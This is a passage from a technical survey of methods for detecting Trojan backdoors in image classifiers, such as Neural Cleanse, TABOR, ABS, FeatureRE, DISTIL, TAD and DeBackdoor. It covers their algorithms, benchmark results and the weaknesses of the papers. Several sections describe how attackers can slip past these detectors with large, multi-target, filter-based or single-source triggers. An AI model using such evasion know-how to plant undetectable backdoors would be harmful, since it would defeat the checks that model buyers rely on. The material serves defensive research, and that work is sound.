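A search can build up a trigger gradually because a network's outputs usually respond to part of one, whereas a blind query has to contain the whole trigger by luck. In the earlier example, the trigger's 25 greyscale pixels must all be bright. If brightening any one of them raises the target class's score slightly, the gradient is positive at all 25, and a defender who follows it brightens them together. A larger trigger then makes the search only slightly harder.

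With white-box access, a defender needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, which gives the effect of changing each pixel value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values. A defender with black-box access can estimate the gradient by changing one value at a time and reading the outputs, which takes 3,072 extra queries per step, or can make a rougher estimate with fewer queries.

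Following the gradient only works if part of a trigger has some effect. With the cryptographic Trojans of Goldwasser and colleagues, part of a trigger has no effect, so no efficient search finds them. The gradient also leads towards ordinary features. For example, painting the shape of a 7 onto an image makes a digit model answer 7 whether or not the model has a Trojan. A search therefore finds something in every model, and the defender must distinguish planted triggers from ordinary features, which Neural Cleanse does by size.

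### One search for each class

In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues describe a candidate trigger by a mask *m* and a pattern Δ. Adding it to a clean image *x* works as in MNTD's formula, but without the transparency term:

*x*′ = (1 − *m*)·*x* + *m*·Δ.

For each pixel, the pattern holds a colour and the mask holds a number between 0 and 1. The intermediate values let an optimiser grow or shrink the mask smoothly, although a real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't.

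For a class *t*, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the suspect model's output, and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model confidently chooses *t*. The term |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. At each step, the optimiser adds the current candidate to some clean images, computes the loss, and changes the mask and pattern slightly in the direction that reduces it.

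The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too low, the mask spreads across the image, and if it is too high, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during optimisation so that the finished trigger makes the network classify more than 99 per cent of the clean images as *t*.

The defender does not know the target class, so they repeat the search for every class and compare the masks. The mask for the target class need be no larger than the attacker's patch, since that patch already makes the network output that class. For a class without a trigger, the mask has to cover enough of the image to override whatever the image shows.

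### The outlier test on ten masks

Suppose that ten searches on a digit model produce masks of these (invented) sizes.

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62 | 3 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 71 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 58 | 7 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 66 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 75 | 10 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 69 | 4 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 60 | 5 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 14 | 51 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 64 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 73 | 8 | 0.98 |

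The median size is 65, and the median of the ten distances from it is 5.5. Multiplying 5.5 by 1.4826, a constant that makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes are normally distributed, gives 8.15. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by 8.15. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median, so here it flags only class 7.

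The test uses medians because one extreme value barely changes them. If it used the mean and standard deviation, class 7 would be only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, because its small mask lowers the mean and increases the standard deviation.

### What Neural Cleanse found

Wang and colleagues tested six Trojaned models. They poisoned four themselves, one for digits, one for traffic signs and two for face recognition. The trigger was a white square in the bottom-right corner, covering roughly 1 per cent of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from another team, who had designed each trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly and then partly retrained the model. Those triggers covered 7 per cent of the image. All six models had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. In two of the face models, Neural Cleanse also flagged classes that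 the attacker had not targeted, 23 in one and one in the other.

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5 per cent of images, but they differed from the originals. In the four poisoned models they appeared in the same corner as the originals and were usually a little smaller, though in one face model a square of 576 pixels shrank to 171. In the other team's models, a trigger of 3,481 pixels was recovered as one of 311 pixels in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, and that the size penalty then removes any pixels the Trojan does not need. A recovered trigger is therefore good evidence that a model contains a shortcut, but a poor guide to what the attacker's trigger looked like. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) notes that researchers long cared more about finding the right class than about reconstructing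 the trigger precisely, partly because the recovered pattern often looked so unlike the planted one.

### Where the premises fail

The method assumes that the trigger is small, is the same on every image, and sends images of all classes to one target. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion quite effective when its conditions hold, as was the case in more than half of the TrojAI datasets. Wang and colleagues themselves tested some cases that break the assumptions.

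Neural Cleanse tested larger white squares on a traffic-sign model with 43 classes and images of 32 by 32 pixels. It detected squares up to 14 pixels wide, about 19 per cent of the image. For larger squares, the mask for the target class was as large as those for innocent classes. Detection also fails in the invented example if the mask for class 7 has a size of 50 instead of 14. The mask is still the smallest of the ten, but its index is 1.84, so the model passes. The limit on trigger size depends on how large the innocent masks are. It was 18 per cent of the image for digits and 39 per cent for a face model with 1,283 classes.

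Neural Cleanse did less well in later tests by rivals. In *ABS* (2019), Liu, Lee and colleagues planted Trojans in models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. On one architecture, Neural Cleanse detected every trigger that covered up to 4 per cent of the image, 40 per cent of those that covered 6 per cent, and none that were larger. This was partly because the optimiser starts from random values and can settle on the wrong pattern. When the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target class was "airplane", the optimiser produced something close to the rectangle in 60 per cent of runs and a shape that was probably a wing in the rest.

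An attacker can also plant several Trojans with different targets. Detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets on the traffic-sign model, or more than 3 of the 10 on the digit model. The searches still recovered a correct trigger for every target class, but the outlier test could not reliably separate those classes from the rest. If five of ten classes have masks of 13 to 17 pixels and the rest have masks of 58 to 66, the median falls between the two groups and no index is above 1. A person reading the list of sizes would notice the two groups, so Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the triggers by eye. The test also cannot work on a model with two classes, because both masks are equally far from the median and each index is 0.67 whatever the sizes are.

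Using several triggers for the same target interferes less with detection. When the triggers were nine white squares in different places, one search recovered only one of them, but one is enough to reject the model. Removing the Trojans took three rounds of searching and retraining.

A trigger that works on only one source class is a more serious problem. The search for the target class uses images of every class, and the attacker's patch does nothing to most of them. The optimiser has to override those images with ordinary features, so the mask comes out at a normal size. The remedy is to search each source-target pair separately, using only images of the source class. Wang and colleagues tried this on one digit model and it worked. For the face model with 1,283 classes, it would take about 1.6 million searches, or about 278 days at 14.6 seconds per search on their graphics card. They mention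 a divide-and-conquer method that might avoid most of this computation, but did not test it.

The method fails more completely when the trigger differs from image to image. A sepia filter changes each pixel by an amount that depends on its original colour, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce it. Even with the full training set, Neural Cleanse detected only 17 to 33 per cent of the filter Trojans in Liu and colleagues' tests.

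### Searching without clean images

A buyer may have no clean images to paste candidates onto. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepInspect* (2019), generate substitutes by model inversion. They adjust an artificial image until the suspect model confidently assigns it to a given class, and do the same for every class. (Two of them, Huili Chen and Farinaz Koushanfar, later worked on TAD.)

The defender then trains a single generator for all classes, a network that takes random numbers and a class *t* and outputs a trigger for *t*. Its loss is high if the trigger fails to get the substitute images classified as *t*, if the altered images do not pass for originals, or if the trigger's total size exceeds the defender's limit. After training, the defender generates a trigger for each class and runs an outlier test much like the one above, but calculates the spread only from triggers smaller than the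 median.

DeepInspect correctly classified all five Trojaned benchmark models and their clean counterparts. On traffic signs, it detected square triggers of every size that Chen and colleagues tried, while Neural Cleanse missed those 2, 12 and 16 pixels wide. Chen and colleagues also planted a trigger that sends each image to a random class from a set of targets. DeepInspect detected this Trojan with three and five target classes but not with seven, and Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases.

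In these comparisons, however, Neural Cleanse had to use the same reconstructed images as DeepInspect. When Chen and colleagues gave both clean data, the two methods performed about equally. DeepInspect can therefore search for triggers without clean data, but it is not obviously better at finding them.

Chen and colleagues describe it as black-box because it needs only the confidence scores. But both the inversion and the generator's training reduce a loss that depends on the suspect model's output, normally by gradient descent through that model. A defender who can only send queries would have to estimate those gradients, which takes many queries, as described earlier.

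### Ruling out the wrong patterns

*TABOR* (2019) keeps the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse and addresses the problem of false triggers. It starts by examining the wrong patterns that the optimiser returned for traffic-sign models. Some were huge or scattered in specks, some covered the sign itself, and some contained the real trigger along with a large area around it that was irrelevant.

The method adds a penalty to the loss for each of these faults:

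- a large mask, or colour outside the mask;
- differences between neighbouring mask values, which are high for a scattered pattern;
- a wrong answer when the masked region is cut out of the image, which suggests that the mask was hiding the sign;
- failure of the trigger to produce the target class on its own, with the rest of the image blank.

TABOR also replaces mask size in the outlier test with a score that combines size, smoothness, attack success rate and the model's accuracy in the last two checks.

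On a traffic-sign model whose trigger was a white square of 8 by 8 pixels in the bottom-right corner, Neural Cleanse recovered 58 per cent of the trigger, and 58 per cent of the area it recovered belonged to the trigger. TABOR recovered 98 per cent of the trigger, and 95 per cent of the area it recovered belonged to the trigger. It recovered only 26 to 52 per cent of a small Firefox logo. The TABOR paper reports that the method identified the planted Trojan in all settings, though it typically also flagged some classes in the same models that had no Trojan. The paper also reports that Neural Cleanse often missed square triggers between 6 and 14 pixels wide on traffic signs, a range in which Wang and colleagues had reported success. Each team trained its own models, and neither paper establishes why the results differ.

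The penalties help by describing the expected trigger more narrowly. TABOR assumes that the trigger is a geometric shape or common symbol in a corner of the image, because a trigger in the middle might cover something important. The extra penalties don't help find a Trojan whose trigger doesn't fit this description, and may make it harder to find.

### Stimulating neurons to find suspects

ABS, short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts with the network's internal neurons. Liu and colleagues reason that a successful Trojan must leave at least one neuron whose activity pushes the model towards the target class regardless of what else is in the image. The defender runs a clean image through the model, then varies one neuron in a layer while holding the layer's other neurons at their observed values, and records the score of each class. In their example, raising a neuron's activation from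 20, its value on a clean image, to about 70 increases the target class's score from 0.1 to 1.2.

The defender repeats this for every neuron and for one image of each class. A neuron is suspicious if it raises the output for the same class on all the images, and raises it much more than the output for any other class. Taking the smallest rise across the images removes neurons that matter only for certain images. Comparing that class's rise with the second-largest rise removes neurons for features that several classes share.

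This still leaves benign neurons that respond to strong ordinary features, so the defender takes the ten most suspicious neurons and searches for a trigger for each. The optimiser looks for a small mask and pattern that activate the suspect neuron while leaving the other neurons in its layer unchanged. This is usually impossible for a benign neuron, because ordinary features activate many neurons together. For filter triggers, the optimiser looks for a simple transformation of the whole image instead of a patch. The defender then tests each recovered trigger on images that the search did not use.

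Despite its name, ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) belongs with trigger search. It stimulates neurons rather than inputs, and only to produce a list of suspect neurons. It then judges whether the model is trojaned by testing whether a recovered trigger works.

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 Trojaned and 144 clean models, with one image per class. The best triggers recovered from the Trojaned models succeeded on 77 to 100 per cent of images. Those recovered from most clean models did far worse, but a few reached 80 per cent, with patterns that resembled deer antlers. The table comparing ABS with Neural Cleanse reports two different measures as "detection rates". The figures for ABS, 90 to 100 per cent, are the average success rates of its recovered triggers, while those for Neural Cleanse are shares of models detected.

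ABS assumes that each target has one trigger, which works on images of any class, and that a single neuron is enough to reveal the Trojan. Liu and colleagues found that one neuron was enough in every model they studied, but acknowledge that a more sophisticated attacker might spread the effect over several neurons.

### Searching in the model's internal features

Some Trojans don't use a patch. WaNet bends the image slightly, and an input-aware Trojan generates a different pattern for each image. The changed pixels differ from image to image, but the model must still respond to the trigger each time. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) therefore looks inside the network for what these Trojans have in common. It finds that a small group of internal neurons takes nearly the same values on most trigger-carrying images, regardless of what else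 the image shows.

The detector FeatureRE splits the network at its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into internal features, and the second turns features into a class. FeatureRE then searches for a mask over the features, which marks the neurons that carry the Trojan, and a trigger function, which is itself a neural network that alters images. The optimiser adjusts the mask and the function in turn so that the second part of the network chooses the target class when the marked neurons take the values they have on altered images.

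Without limits, such a flexible search could make any model misbehave, so FeatureRE requires the altered image to stay close to the original, the marked neurons to have nearly the same values on every altered image, and the mask to cover no more than about 5 per cent of the features. The defender flags the model if the recovered Trojan succeeds on more than 80 per cent of images.

Wang, Mei and colleagues compared five searches on CIFAR-10, using 20 Trojaned models for each kind of trigger and 20 clean models. The defender had ten clean images per class. One of the searches, K-Arm, saves time by concentrating on the classes that look most promising as the search proceeds.

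| | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-Arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, detected of 20 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Filter, detected of 20 | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| Warped image, detected of 20 | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Different for each image, detected of 20 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Clean models flagged of 20 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

All five methods handle a patch, but the rest of the table shows how much the four older ones depend on having one. TABOR flagged three of the 20 models with warped-image Trojans, the same number as among the clean models, so it did no better than chance on these. ABS has a special search for filters and did much better on them than the other three older methods.

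Wang, Mei and colleagues also compared FeatureRE, which searches for triggers, with two methods of output stimulation on warped-image Trojans. FeatureRE had a clear advantage over the litmus patterns of Kolouri and colleagues, detecting 17 of 20 Trojaned models while the patterns detected 1. Its advantage over MNTD was moderate. In that comparison, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 Trojaned models and flagged no clean ones, while MNTD detected 16 and flagged 4 of 20 clean models.

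FeatureRE replaces the assumption that a trigger is fixed in the pixels with a similar one about the features. It still needs clean images and would have difficulty with a trigger that changes the image drastically. *Isolate Trigger* likewise reports that triggers covering the full image remain significantly harder to detect.

### Guiding the search with a diffusion model

All these searches can settle on an adversarial perturbation, a faint pattern that changes a model's answer without any Trojan. Clean models are vulnerable to such patterns too, so finding one says little. Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025), in *DISTIL*, try to avoid them by restricting the search to patterns that a diffusion model can generate. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. It learned from real images, so its outputs cover a far narrower range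 than all possible arrangements of pixels. (Hossein Mirzaei also worked on TRODO.)

The defender chooses a source class and a target class and starts the diffusion model from noise. At every step, the suspect classifier's gradient shows how to change the unfinished image *x* so as to increase

log [ *f*(target | *x*) / *f*(source | *x*) ],

where *f* is the probability that the classifier gives to each class. The diffusion model's next step combines its own estimate of a cleaner image with a push in that direction. The defender also adds a little fresh random noise each time, because adversarial perturbations tend to be fragile and noise disrupts them. The finished image is a candidate trigger if the classifier assigns it to the target class with high probability (at least 0.9 in the published algorithm). Otherwise, the defender starts again from new noise.

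The paper calls the method data-free because generating the trigger uses no clean data, although scoring it does. The defender adds the candidate trigger to held-out images of the source class and measures how far, on average, the target's probability exceeds the source's. The model's score is the highest score over all source-target pairs. A clean model may also confidently classify the generated pattern, but the pattern should have less effect when added to other images.

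Mirzaei and colleagues tested DISTIL on BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks, using three image datasets and eleven kinds of attack. On average, it classified 90.4 per cent of models correctly on CIFAR-10, 88.7 per cent on traffic signs and 86.2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. The averages for Neural Cleanse were 62.0, 59.6 and 54.8 per cent. DISTIL was the most accurate of twelve detectors on 25 of the 33 combinations of dataset and attack. For input-aware Trojans, which defeated most of the older searches in the table above, its accuracy was between 90 and 93 per cent. For all-to-all Trojans, its accuracy ranged from 81 to 91 per cent, depending on the attack.

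The older detectors scored lower in the DISTIL evaluation than elsewhere, so the size of DISTIL's lead is uncertain. On patch Trojans in CIFAR-10 models, K-Arm classified every model correctly in Wang, Mei and colleagues' test, but only 75.7 per cent in the DISTIL evaluation. ABS's accuracy was 95 per cent in the first and 73.5 per cent in the second. The models and settings differed, and each team presumably knew its own detector best. K-Arm also beat DISTIL in three of six TrojAI rounds. On TrojAI models that locate objects in a scene, DISTIL's accuracy was only 63.7 per cent, though no other method exceeded 54.3 per cent.

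*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) still uses the 2019 scheme of searching for one trigger per class and looking for an outlier. It examines versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after an outside company has adapted them for a customer. It limits how much any pixel may change instead of penalising the size of a mask, and it needs only about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside the model's task.

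### What a search costs

Zhang and colleagues are right that the full version of Neural Cleanse is slow on models with many classes. The face model, with 1,283 classes, took 5.2 hours, and Wang and colleagues give a time of up to 17 days for their largest models. But they noticed that the target class usually stands out early. In the face model, its rank settled after about 12 optimiser steps. They therefore stopped every search early and finished only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 random ones for comparison. This reduced the time to 1.3 hours and still identified the target.

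The table gives the number of searches for a model with *K* classes, with some of the times reported.

| Detector | Searches | Reported time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | *K* | 5.2 hours for 1,283 classes |
| Neural Cleanse, stopping early | *K* short, about 200 full | 1.3 hours for the same model |
| DeepInspect | one generator for all classes | 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse for 2,622 classes |
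| ABS | 10, after stimulating every neuron | 5.1 hours for 2,622 classes |
| DISTIL | *K*(*K* − 1) | 14.4 hours for up to 130 classes |
| Fast DISTIL | *K* | 12 minutes for the same models |

The times come from different hardware, so they can be compared reliably only within one paper. DeepInspect has to train its generator even when there are few classes, and for ten classes Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast. The running time of ABS depends more on the number of neurons than on the number of classes. On the face model with 2,622 classes, its stimulation took 5 hours and its searches took 5 minutes. Neural Cleanse had not finished the same model after 96 hours, but Liu and colleagues had it search every class in full, whereas Wang and colleagues had used early stopping for face models of that size. On a CIFAR-10 model with 110 layers and ten classes, ABS was only slightly faster, taking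 1,270 seconds compared with 1,370 for Neural Cleanse.

Fast DISTIL saves time by trying only one source class for each target, the one whose internal features least resemble the target's. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a pattern able to turn the most dissimilar class into the target must be exploiting an especially strong shortcut. A Trojan that works only on some other source class might not affect that pair, although they report that testing only one source class did not reduce accuracy. The supplement to *DISTIL* lists times for both versions. On the earliest TrojAI models, which had only five classes, the full method took less than four minutes.

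## Trying candidate triggers from a restricted family

A defender without gradients can still look for a trigger by trying a list of candidates. The list has to be short, but even a plain square can have any of 16.8 million colours at each size and position. This method is therefore practical only if a rough copy of a trigger works nearly as well as the original.

In *TAD*, Zhang, Chen and Koushanfar (2021) built a detector on this idea. They also criticized earlier detectors, and repeated the criticism in the 2022 extension. The word "adaptive" in the extension's title refers to how the detector explores a model. They did not test either version against attackers who adapt to the detector.

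Both papers use models from the third TrojAI image round. According to *image-classification-dec2020*, a description of that round by the US standards institute NIST, the models recognise between 5 and 25 kinds of invented traffic sign on road scenes, and half of the models have Trojans. Single-colour polygons trigger half of the Trojans, and photo filters trigger the other half.

### Which features of a trigger matter

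Zhang and colleagues began with models whose triggers they knew. They changed one feature of a polygon trigger at a time, left the others correct, and measured the share of images that the model then got wrong.

| Feature changed | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Location | 100% |
| Shape | 80–100% |
| Colour | 0–100% |
| Size | 0–100% |
| Rotation (2022 only) | 0–100% |

The trigger's location matters little, probably because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the trigger works anywhere on the image. In their 2022 extension, they limited this claim to certain areas, and found that most effective triggers worked in one quarter of the image and few worked elsewhere.

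Shape also matters little, so the detector replaces every polygon with a square. Colour and size can make a trigger fail completely, so the detector has to search over both. According to the extension's text, rotation changes little, but in its table rotation has the same range as colour and size. The detector does not vary rotation.

### Coloured squares

The 2021 detector first looks for polygon triggers:

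1. It picks a random colour and makes squares of that colour in nine sizes.
2. It pastes each square onto the centre of clean images from one class.
3. It counts a square as effective if the model chooses a wrong class with a score of at least 0.999.
4. It flags the model if more than three squares are effective. Otherwise it moves on to the next class.
5. If no class leads to a flag, it starts again with a new random colour, and gives up after a fixed number of colours.

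The high cut-off in step 3 removes cases where a large square hides the sign and the model can only guess. Step 4 is needed because some squares also make clean models misclassify signs. Zhang and colleagues found that Trojaned models tend to respond to more of the nine sizes, and that a threshold of three best separated Trojaned from clean models. The test would miss a Trojan that worked at only one exact size.

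The paper describes the method as looking for a strong bias towards one class, but the published procedure counts any wrong class. It could therefore also flag a model that gives a different wrong answer for each size.

### Why one colour is not enough

One random colour exposes 54.14 per cent of the Trojaned models. If every colour had that chance independently, four colours would expose

1 − (1 − 0.5414)⁴ = 95.6 per cent

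of them, and five would expose 98.0 per cent. (The 2021 paper gives the number of colours as four in the text and five in its list of settings.)

This calculation assumes that all Trojaned models are equally easy to expose. Suppose instead that half of them respond to 90 per cent of colours and the other half to about 18 per cent. One colour still exposes 54 per cent of the models on average, but four colours expose only 78 per cent, because most of the extra attempts are made on models that the first colour would have exposed.

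The 2021 results on 288 held-out models suggest that this is a real problem. The paper lists separate "AUCs" for clean, polygon and filter models, but these figures cannot be AUCs, because an AUC needs both clean and Trojaned models. They exactly match the shares of models classified correctly: 127 of 144 clean models, 64 of 72 with polygon triggers and 66 of 72 with filter triggers. The detector missed eight polygon models, while a detection rate of 95.6 per cent would have meant missing about three.

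Each added colour also raises the chance of wrongly flagging a clean model. If each colour wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean models, and these errors are independent, four colours wrongly flag almost 8 per cent. In the extension, Zhang and colleagues tested different numbers of colours on 50 polygon models and 50 clean ones. Accuracy rose up to four colours and then fell as false alarms accumulated.

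### Five photo filters

If the squares do not expose a Trojan, the detector applies five photo filters to the clean images of each class, including a black-and-white filter and a strong sepia filter. It tries squares first because they sometimes set off filter Trojans, whereas filters do not set off polygon Trojans.

Filters also change some clean models' predictions, but rarely for every image. The 2021 version therefore flags a model only if a class has at least as many confident wrong predictions as there are images. As published, the procedure adds up wrong predictions across all five filters, so it can flag a model even if no single filter causes errors on every image. The extension makes the required number adjustable, because some filter Trojans don't work on every image.

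NIST's *image-classification-aug2020*, which describes the previous round, lists the five filters that the builders used: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. The third round kept the same design and added adversarial training, which makes a model more resistant to small misleading changes. Zhang and colleagues tried exactly those five filters, and they state that the detector is given the candidates. The correct trigger was therefore always on the list for half of the Trojaned models. An attacker outside a contest could use any filter or make a new one.

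### Counting the queries

Testing squares of nine sizes and four colours on a ten-class model takes 360 queries if the defender uses one image per class and one location. The TrojAI data provides 10 or 20 example images per class, and using ten raises the total to 3,600. The extension pastes squares at the centres of all four quarters of the image, which raises it to 14,400. The filters add 500 queries (10 classes × 10 images × 5 filters).

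These maximums apply to models that pass, because the detector stops as soon as it flags a model. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of classes. The defender does not need a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, because the model's output identifies the trigger's target class.

These models take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so estimating a single gradient one input value at a time would take 150,528 extra queries, about ten times as many as the entire search. Because the search needs so few queries, it is well suited to a defender who has only black-box access.

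### The comparison with ABS

The extension compares the method with two white-box detectors on 288 TrojAI models.

| Detector | AUC | Cross-entropy loss | Stated 95% interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | 0.9027 | 0.3184 | ± 0.0754 |
| ABS | 0.9104 | 0.3552 | ± 0.0717 |
| Neural Cleanse | – | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method is better than ABS because its loss is lower, and they call loss the essential score. But the difference is 0.037, about half of either interval, which is too small to show that one detector is better. Testing both detectors on the same models might allow a more precise comparison, but the paper gives no interval for the difference. ABS has the higher AUC, though by less than 0.01, which is also too small a difference to favor either detector.

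The lower loss also depends heavily on the probabilities the method reports. It gives one fixed probability to every model it flags and another to every model it passes, and Zhang and colleagues say that both should be tuned to the dataset. The 2021 losses match those of a detector that assigns 0.9 to flagged models and 0.1 to the rest, which are almost ideal values for a detector that is wrong about one time in ten. With an AUC of 0.9027, the 2022 version was right about 260 times out of 288. If it had assigned 0.99 and 0.01 instead while flagging the same models, its loss would have been about 0.46, well above that of ABS.

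Neural Cleanse has no score because, according to Zhang and colleagues, it does not work at all in this setting. They blame its search for a minimal trigger in a fixed location, but that can't be the whole explanation, since their own squares also go in fixed locations. The filters, and the Trojans that affect only one or two source classes, are more obvious problems for it. Without a score, the table does not show how badly it fails.

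This table gives little support to the claim that earlier detectors have limited effectiveness, because the only earlier detector with a score does about as well as the new one. The new method's advantage is that it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

### Running times in the two versions

The first paper's abstract gives an average of 7.1 minutes per model, but its results table lists 122,400 seconds for "144" test models, which would be 14.2 minutes each. The 144 is evidently a mistake, because Kulp-McDowall's (2020) announcement of the round, *Round 3 is Now Live!*, lists 288 test models, which brings the average to 7.1 minutes. Kulp-McDowall also set a limit of 36 hours for the whole set, or 7.5 minutes per model, so TAD finished two hours under the limit.

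The extension took three times as long.

| Models | AUC, 2021 | AUC, 2022 | Minutes per model, 2021 | Minutes per model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 public models | 0.890 | 0.94 | 10.8 | 39.0 |
| Next 100 public models | 0.900 | 0.96 | 18.8 | 50.5 |
| 288 test models | 0.906 | 0.9027 | 7.1 | 21.5 |

At 21.5 minutes per model, the extension would have needed 103 hours for the test set, far beyond the contest's limit. Different hardware may explain part of the increase, since TAD ran on the contest's server and the extension on the team's own machine, but the extra locations probably explain most of it. Zhang and colleagues report that using four locations takes about three times as long as using one.

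The extra time improved results on the public models, which the team could use to choose settings, but did not clearly improve them on the others. The extension describes its 288 models as test data in one place and holdout data in another. The AUC fell slightly from 0.906 if they were the test models, but rose from 0.892 if they were the held-out models, which amounts to about three more models classified correctly. The extension's abstract gives an AUC of 0.93, higher than either version achieved on models outside the public set.

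Neither paper times ABS or Neural Cleanse on the same models, so the claim that earlier detectors are slow also lacks a direct test.

### When a rough copy is not enough

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that a Trojan responds to more than its original trigger. The researchers measured the average shift that a trigger causes in a model's internal features, then altered clean images to produce the same shift without the trigger. The model assigned these images to the target class more than 90 per cent of the time, even after defences had reduced the original trigger's success to chance.

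This is weaker support for TAD than it may seem, because Abad and colleagues used gradients to compute a separate alteration for every image, whereas TAD needs a single square that works on many images. Such separate alterations can fool clean models too.

An attacker can also train a Trojan to be less tolerant of changes to its trigger. TrojAI's builders did this in the fourth round, which opened two months before the TAD paper appeared. TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced several triggers per model and conditions on when they work. Some Trojans in the TrojAI tests require a certain colour. If such a Trojan accepts only colours within 32 steps of the original in each of the three 256-level channels, a random colour has at most a 1.6 per cent chance of working, and trying four gives a 6 per cent chance that at least one works. Neither paper by Zhang and colleagues reports results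 from the fourth round.

Tolerance can also be low in models that locate objects in a scene. Reese and colleagues describe attackers who train such a model to respond only to one specific pattern. The best triggers that a gradient search recovered from these models often worked only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, which made them hard to distinguish from patches that fool clean models. Some Trojans have no tolerance at all. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes ImpNet, where a tampered compiler adds a Trojan that responds only to extremely specific binary patterns, which no list of coloured squares would contain.

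### DeBackdoor

A defender can cover more triggers by adjusting promising candidates instead of working through a fixed list. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) adjusts candidates from several families of trigger, including patches, faint overlays, filters and image warping. Like TAD, it needs only black-box access and a few clean images.

The search needs a score that shows whether a small adjustment helped. The attack success rate is too coarse for this, because an adjustment can bring many images closer to the target class without moving any of them across. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smooth version. For each image *x* with the candidate trigger added, they take the margin *δ*(*x*), which is the target class's probability minus the highest probability of any other class. Over *b* images, the score is

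(1/*b*) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−*λδ*(*x*))).

When *λ* is very large, each image counts as 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it does not, so the score equals the ordinary success rate. A smaller *λ* gives partial credit. With *λ* = 10, for example, an image whose margin improves from −0.2 to −0.1 raises its contribution from 0.12 to 0.27, although the model's answer has not changed. (Popovic and colleagues recommend *λ* = 0.6, but with that value the formula as printed can never exceed 0.65, while they report scores above 0.99. The program presumably scales something differently.)

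DeBackdoor searches for triggers by simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger from one family and repeatedly makes a small random change, such as moving a patch or altering one of its pixels. It keeps every change that raises the score. Early on, it also keeps many changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre trigger, but it keeps fewer of these as the search continues. The defender runs a search for each possible target class and flags the model if any trigger scores above 95 per cent. Unlike Neural Cleanse, DeBackdoor does not compare classes with each other, so it still works when one model has several targets.

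This thoroughness takes many more queries. With the recommended 10,000 steps and 32 images, one class takes about 320,000 queries. Ten classes therefore take about 3.2 million for a single family, compared with fewer than 15,000 for the extension of TAD. That is practical on the defender's own graphics card, where a patch search takes about a minute per class on the larger networks, but it could be impractical through a paid online service.

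Triggers that work on only one source class take even longer to find, because each source-target pair needs its own search. A traffic-sign model with 43 classes has 1,806 such pairs, which would take about 30 hours at a minute each, though the searches can run in parallel.

### What DeBackdoor detected

Popovic and colleagues first tested DeBackdoor on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition. Its AUC was 1.0 for overlay triggers on all four datasets and for patches on three of them. The AUC for patches on handwritten digits was 0.9 because the search allowed patches large enough to redraw a digit, and such patches work on clean models too. The defender must therefore choose a maximum trigger size without knowing how large the attacker's trigger is.

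A second experiment used four datasets and included Trojans that affect only one source class. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of Trojaned models detected across the datasets. No detector wrongly flagged more than 5 per cent of clean models.

| Source classes and trigger | DeBackdoor | ABS | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, patch | 100 | 37–71 | 75–100 |
| All, overlay | 90–100 | 22–64 | 68–100 |
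| All, filter | 96–100 | 21–73 | 13–51 |
| One, patch | 88–100 | 35–56 | 0–23 |
| One, overlay | 76–100 | 15–40 | 0–33 |
| One, filter | 74–100 | 13–32 | 0–28 |

DeBackdoor did much better than two white-box detectors, although it had less access to the models. Its advantage was largest for Trojans with one source class, which it searches for explicitly. However, most of the figures for the other detectors come from the paper that introduced FreeEagle, another rival detector, rather than from new runs. The comparison does not include TAD.

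DeBackdoor's search families also closely match the test Trojans. For example, the warping in WaNet depends on a small grid of random numbers. The attackers in the experiment used grids three to six cells wide, and DeBackdoor searched exactly those widths. Its AUC of 1.00 on WaNet therefore shows that the search works when the defender knows how the attacker generates triggers. TAD had a similar advantage because it was given the five filters.

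Results on another attack, LIRA, are more informative because the search family only approximated LIRA's triggers. LIRA trains a network to generate different faint noise for every image, while DeBackdoor looked for one fixed noise pattern. It found patterns that worked well enough to separate Trojaned from clean models, again with an AUC of 1.00. Popovic and colleagues conclude that training a model on varying triggers also makes it respond to fixed ones the attacker never planned.

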